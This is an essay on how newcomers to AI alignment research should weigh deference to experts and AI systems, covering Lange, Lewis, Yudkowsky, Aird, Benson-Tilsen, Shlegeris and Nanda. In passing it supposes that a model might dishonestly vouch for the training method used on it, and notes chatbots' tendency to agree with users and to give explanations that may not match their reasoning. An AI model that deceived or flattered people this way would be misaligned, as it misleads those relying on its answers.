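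Hauswald has the better case if the question is only what to believe. A source can be indifferent to the truth and still be right more often than you are. Accountability matters indirectly, because a person who will suffer for mistakes has a motive to avoid them. If a source lacks that motive, you need more direct evidence that it is reliable. Zagzebski's own argument from self-trust doesn't extend easily to AI, because it depends on other people's faculties being like yours, but the track record argument applies to anything that gives answers.

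In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange (2025) rejects what he calls AI preemptionism, the view that the output of a recognised AI authority should replace your own reasons. He thinks the usual objections to preemption are even stronger when the authority is an AI system. He does see the view's appeal, since some systems read certain scans more accurately than doctors and never get tired.

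One such objection is that authorities sometimes overlook things you know. Lange thinks people are especially likely to miss this with a very accurate system, because they assume it has already considered everything. Human experts who are out of their depth often hesitate or contradict themselves, but an AI system may give a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. AI systems can also influence what people read, and so shape the beliefs people would use to judge the systems. This resembles Lackey's worry about closed groups.

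Lange also worries about a doctor who accepts an AI system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan led to it. The doctor gives up their own medical reasoning and gets none in return. This objection applies better to image classifiers than to chatbots, which will explain their answers if you ask. But a chatbot's explanation may not describe how it reached the answer.

Lange proposes that you defer to an AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider your deference in any of four situations:

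- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- **Reliability undermining:** there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** you have independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but in practice it is close to Grundmann's version of preemption. On both views, you should follow the authority unless the question falls outside its domain or you know something it doesn't. Grundmann also lets you reject an expert's claim because other experts disagree.

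For a newcomer to alignment, Lange's conditions give different results for different questions. The best models are now very good at hard mathematics, so a newcomer who disagrees with one about a hard calculation should usually assume the model is right. But nobody has validated any model's forecasts about whether a training method will keep much more capable models honest. If the developer used that method to train the model, the newcomer has a further reason to doubt its forecast, because a dishonest model might say the method works.

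The condition about novel evidence is easier to handle with an AI system than with a busy senior researcher. Lange suggests giving the system your evidence and asking it again. If its answer stays the same, you have less reason to think it overlooked something. But chatbots tend to agree with their users, so the newcomer should describe the failed experiment without revealing which conclusion they favour.

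Lange's other reason for wanting people to keep weighing their own evidence is that experts who always defer to an AI system may lose their skills. A doctor who has stopped reading scans will eventually be unable to tell when the system has misread one. A newcomer who defers from the start may never acquire such skills, and would then struggle to tell when any of Lange's four conditions applies.

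## How to keep a view of your own while relying on others

Alignment researchers have long disagreed about how much people should trust their own opinions, with answers ranging from hardly at all to a great deal. But much of their practical advice is about what a newcomer should investigate, say and practise, so someone who accepts Zagzebski's thesis, which is about what to believe, could follow most of it.

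### The argument over epistemic modesty

Gregory Lewis, who works on biological risks, argues for deference in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017). He thinks your own opinion should count for no more than that of one other person who judges the question equally well. In his main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges who have shared all their arguments about whether a tree is an oak. Adam still thinks it 80% likely and Beatrice 40%. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either and would settle on 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same, since an opinion isn't more likely to be right just because it is yours.

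If the other person is a much better judge than you, Lewis says you should move almost all the way to their view. Once you have read an atomic clock, he says, you learn practically nothing more about the time from a sundial. In such cases his advice is nearly the same as Zagzebski's, though he reaches it by weighing opinions and usually has a consensus of experts in mind, not one authority.

Lewis still thinks Adam and Beatrice should average their estimates if they can't share the evidence behind them. But he acknowledges in a footnote that averaging sometimes fails, with an example from Hal Finney. Two coins land out of sight, and two people each learn that a different one came up heads. Each puts the chance of two heads at 50%. Averaging keeps them at 50%, but once they hear each other's estimates, both should be certain of two heads, because anyone who had learned of a tail would have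 said 0%.

It can also be hard to decide who the experts are. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible. Explosives experts would probably have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. A newcomer to alignment faces a similar choice between machine learning researchers in general and the smaller group who study alignment. Lewis admits that people may have to think about the question itself to choose.

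In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that modesty makes people ignore what they know about themselves. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and dreamers usually think they are awake. If your only evidence were that you seem to be awake, you would have to put the chance that you are dreaming at about a third. But you have much better evidence than that. Yudkowsky thinks that people who have worked hard to avoid particular errors can likewise consider that work when judging their own reliability. The comparison is too generous, because it is much easier to know that you are awake than that you are a good judge.

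Yudkowsky accepts deferring to particular people whose judgment he has tested, but objects to deferring to majorities or official experts as a general policy. He once spent about two months on a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise a lesson and see what happened. The script failed, and he decided to hesitate before disagreeing with her in future if she had already heard his reasons. He points out that an outsider comparing their reputations would have backed him.

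In the book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, Yudkowsky calls both modesty and immodesty bad heuristics, because people tend to overcorrect. But he thinks modesty does particular harm to people looking for neglected problems, since it discourages them from acting on information that few others have. A reader replied in the comments that Yudkowsky explains why society might overlook a good idea, but not how often an overlooked idea that looks good really is good. This gap is serious because if only one in 20 such ideas is good, a newcomer should expect their own to fail, even if they are right that nobody has tried it.

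Lewis also wants people to try such ideas, because if everyone deferred, nobody would discover when the experts were wrong. But he thinks they should admit that they are probably mistaken. So he and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how confident people should be while doing independent work.

*Against Modesty's Bailey* takes a position between theirs. It accepts other people's opinions as evidence but rejects the rule that you may disagree with experts only if you can name something you know that they don't. Rejecting this rule conflicts with preemption, since Grundmann's version comes close to it.

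### What copying does to a group

Suppose five researchers, each right 70% of the time, agree that a training method will work. If you start from even odds and they judged independently, each opinion multiplies the odds by 7/3, and you can be about 99% confident. If four of them copied the first, you have only one independent opinion and should be 70% confident. An outsider may not be able to tell which has happened.

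This can happen even if everyone reasons well. Suppose researchers study the method one after another, and each finds evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Each announces the answer that seems more likely given that evidence and the earlier announcements. If the first two agree, the third and everyone after her will agree too, whatever their own evidence shows, because two opinions outweigh one. (If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.) Economists call this an information cascade.

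Such a group settles on the right answer only about 84% of the time, however large it grows. If 25 researchers each announced only what their own evidence suggested, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Similarly, a commenter on *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* simulated people guessing a cow's weight in turn and found that the more each person deferred to earlier guesses, the more slowly the crowd's average approached the true weight.

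Yet each researcher who joins the cascade benefits, since 84% is better than 70%. Following the track record argument can therefore make each of them more likely to be right and still leave the group worse informed.

In *Independent impressions* (2021), Michael Aird suggests keeping track of two beliefs. Your independent impression is what you would believe if you ignored the bare fact that other people believe what they do, though you can still consider their reasons. Your all-things-considered belief also takes their opinions into account. Aird tries to say which one he is reporting, and to feel comfortable reporting his independent impression even when experts disagree with it, but he bases his decisions on his all-things-considered belief. For example, his independent impression is that an unrecoverable dystopia could be more likely than human extinction. Few people who have studied such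 risks seem to agree, so he lets their view influence his career but still sometimes mentions his own.

Aird's advice is compatible with preemption. Zagzebski lets people keep their old reasons as long as they don't weigh them on the question at hand, and an independent impression is a record of what those reasons support. A newcomer might say, "From my own reading, I'd give the method a 35% chance of working, but I'd bet on 80% because the senior researcher thinks it will work." Other people can then use the 35% in their own calculations without counting the senior researcher's opinion twice.

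One commenter on *Independent impressions* warns that the records may be hard to keep apart for long, because other people's views gradually influence your own impressions. It helps to write down your impression before asking anyone else.

*11 ways to be less deferential* (2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, encourages people to offer opinions even when they know little. Its author used to feel obliged to read everything relevant first, but AI news arrives too fast for that. The author now thinks that stating a guess and letting others explain why it is wrong is often quicker. Someone who hasn't heard the usual views also can't copy them. The post recommends starting with broad questions, such as whether people should stop developing AI, because these require less technical detail.

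An uninformed opinion can add evidence if it is independent. Suppose you are 70% confident because of one researcher's opinion. If a second person who is right only 55% of the time thinks independently and agrees, you can be 74% confident. If the second person copied the first, you stay at 70%. But four points isn't much, and listeners who mistake a guess for an informed view will become too confident.

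### Saying when you are deferring

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has mentored many newcomers to alignment, thinks people could avoid much of the harm from deferring by admitting that they do it. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), he recalls that he used to give an elaborate technical rationale for working on decision theory. He believed it, but he now wishes he had said that he worked on decision theory mainly because Yudkowsky did. He thinks many people deferred to Yudkowsky like this, and that as a result the field invested too much in technical research and too little in persuading people not to build artificial general intelligence.

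Wei Dai objected in the comments that people who planned to spend their careers on AI risk could have studied the strategic questions and formed their own judgments. He says he thought at the time that several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgments were mistaken. Benson-Tilsen replied that becoming an expert on even one of the strategic questions would take a career.

Wei Dai and Benson-Tilsen both have a point. When people say that they are deferring, others can count the independent opinions correctly. But if five researchers openly copy a sixth, they will still be wrong whenever she is. The people who set a field's direction should therefore follow Wei Dai's advice on the few questions that matter most to the field, and can follow Benson-Tilsen's on the many they will never have time to study.

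Benson-Tilsen gives more detailed advice in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025). He recommends telling people where you got a claim, so that anyone who knows the source is bad can discount it. If someone challenges a view you have borrowed, you can send them to its source. You can also say what would make you stop trusting that source, such as a series of plausible arguments that turned out to be wrong. He describes the people you defer to as stewards of your judgments and says you can take back control at any time, which Zagzebski also allows.

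In his earlier post *Dangers of deference* (2022), he warns against copying beliefs that you have only inferred from someone's behaviour. A newcomer may assume that a senior researcher works on a method because she expects it to succeed, when she may simply enjoy the work or be good at it. The newcomer would then be deferring to an opinion she does not hold, which they could avoid by asking her.

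### Marking the steps you take on trust

*Dangers of deference* also points out that when you borrow a conclusion, you don't get the reasoning behind it, so you can't tell how new evidence should change it. Suppose the senior researcher expects the training method to work because she thinks models that are honest on easy questions will stay honest on hard ones. If an experiment casts doubt on that assumption, she will probably become less confident in the method. A newcomer who has copied only her conclusion won't know that the experiment matters.

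Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, suggests a remedy based on Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Someone writing a proof in Lean can type "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved, and the computer accepts that step for now and checks the rest. Shlegeris thinks people should know where the "sorrys" are in their own arguments.

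The newcomer's argument for the training method might have three steps. The first is that the method makes present models more honest on questions that people can check, which the newcomer has confirmed by experiment. The second is that it will also make much more capable models honest on questions that people can't check, which the newcomer believes because the senior researcher does. The third is that AI companies will use the method properly, which the newcomer has assumed. Once the newcomer has written these steps down, they can defer to the senior researcher on the second without also deferring to her on the third.

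The list also makes losing an authority less damaging. Lackey warned that people who have relied wholly on someone have little to fall back on if that person proves unreliable. If the senior researcher proves unreliable, the newcomer will know that they can still rely on the experiment but need new grounds for the second step.

Shlegeris accepted an early argument for AI safety research as soon as he heard it. He later noticed that it left several questions open, including whether AI would become powerful gradually and whether anyone could do useful work before knowing how people would build it. He still accepts the conclusion, but thinks he should have realised that he had only a sketch of an argument. He wants a community where people can admit that an argument doesn't persuade them, but where nobody looks foolish for acting on the word of someone they trust.

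Ngo replied in the comments that Shlegeris only discusses deference to other effective altruists. If the community is systematically wrong about something, its most experienced members may have worse opinions about it than outsiders. A newcomer can partly guard against this by asking someone outside the field about the steps that everyone inside it accepts.

### Learning to judge for yourself

People can keep two records and mark every borrowed step without ever becoming good judges of research. Those who want to become researchers also need to learn to judge it well. When Neel Nanda entered the field, people told him to form an inside view, meaning one based on his own understanding rather than deference. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda (2022) says he thought this meant he had to work out which research was best before accepting a permanent job, and the stress almost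 made him give up.

He now thinks inside views are useful mainly because they motivate people and improve their research. He doubts that inside views make beliefs more accurate, since he can easily find someone smarter who has thought about a question for longer and adopt that person's view. He tries hard to form his own views but defers a lot when making big decisions. So he largely agrees with Zagzebski about what to believe, even though he wrote one of the field's best-known guides to forming your own views.

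Nanda gives an example in which ten good researchers all believe different things, and you think each has a 10% chance of being right. He thinks you will get much more research done if you pick one, fully adopt their views and work on their agenda, even though they are probably wrong. You can treat their views as a working assumption while still giving them a 10% chance of being right.

To form inside views, Neel Nanda asks researchers how their work would reduce the risk from AI, then repeats the answer in his own words and asks what he got wrong. He also recommends spending an hour writing out the case for working on AI safety and attacking every weak point. In *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety* (2022), he adds that people should concentrate on their own specialty. A PhD takes three to six years and gives someone an expert's view of one tiny area, so nobody should expect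 to have one of the whole field.

There is also a good argument that beginners should defer to experienced researchers more than they do. If they learn mainly from one another, they will repeat mistakes a mentor would have caught at once and fill the field with confident but naive opinions. They need mentors who are willing to teach and to let beginners defer to them, which is partly why training programmes such as MATS pair newcomers with experienced researchers. But if beginners never question their mentors, they will inherit the mentors' blind spots.

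Nanda's experience supports this argument. In *My Research Process* (2025), he says that research taste, which includes knowing which ideas are worth pursuing, is slow to learn because it can take months to find out whether an idea was good. A mentor can give an opinion in minutes. A newcomer could predict the mentor's answer before asking, then adopt the mentor's answer if the prediction was different. As results come in, the newcomer will learn whose judgment is right more often, and so when to stop deferring.

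Jäger's account of authority describes this kind of teaching well. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), he rejects preemption and proposes a "Socratic" approach, in which an authority also helps you weigh your own reasons, so that you gain a better understanding of the subject as well as a belief. Zagzebski grants that people can't get moral understanding from testimony, and the same is probably true of understanding in alignment. A newcomer can learn from testimony that a training method fails, but they need to understand why it fails to invent a better one.

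Preemption only concerns what to believe in the meantime, so it doesn't stop anyone from seeking this understanding, but it could weaken their motive to do so. *Dangers of deference* argues that if you are going to defer anyway, new information seems irrelevant, so you stop looking for it. Newcomers who defer therefore need some other reason to keep studying, such as wanting to do original research.

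### Choosing what to work on

A newcomer may also have to follow a senior person's plan while doubting the belief behind it. A team can't build anything large if each member follows a different design, so someone has to decide. This is practical authority in Raz's sense, and the newcomer can accept it without changing their mind about which design is best. If they think the plan is wrong, they should say so, since the person in charge may have missed something. They should also check occasionally that they haven't started to believe the plan's assumptions just from working with them every day.

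People who can choose their own projects must decide which of Aird's two records to act on. A commenter on *Independent impressions* argued for the independent impression, because the community's work will then be spread across many views, whereas people who all act on similar all-things-considered beliefs may crowd into the most popular option. *Dangers of deference* similarly recommends giving substantial weight in decisions to what you can see for yourself. Aird replied to the commenter that people also differ in their skills. If Alice is much better suited to the problem that Bob thinks is more important, and Bob is suited to the one that Alice favours, both may do best to swap.

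The advice to act on your own impression conflicts with preemption, since the track record argument is strongest when someone has to act. But unlike Raz's shareholder, who decides alone, researchers share a field. Suppose exactly one of two approaches will work, and ten researchers all accept an authority's view that the first has a 60% chance. If they all work on the first, there is a 40% chance that nobody is working on the right one. If six work on the first and four on the second, somebody is certain to be working on the right one. A newcomer can therefore fully accept the authority's odds and still choose the second approach, especially if few others are working on it.
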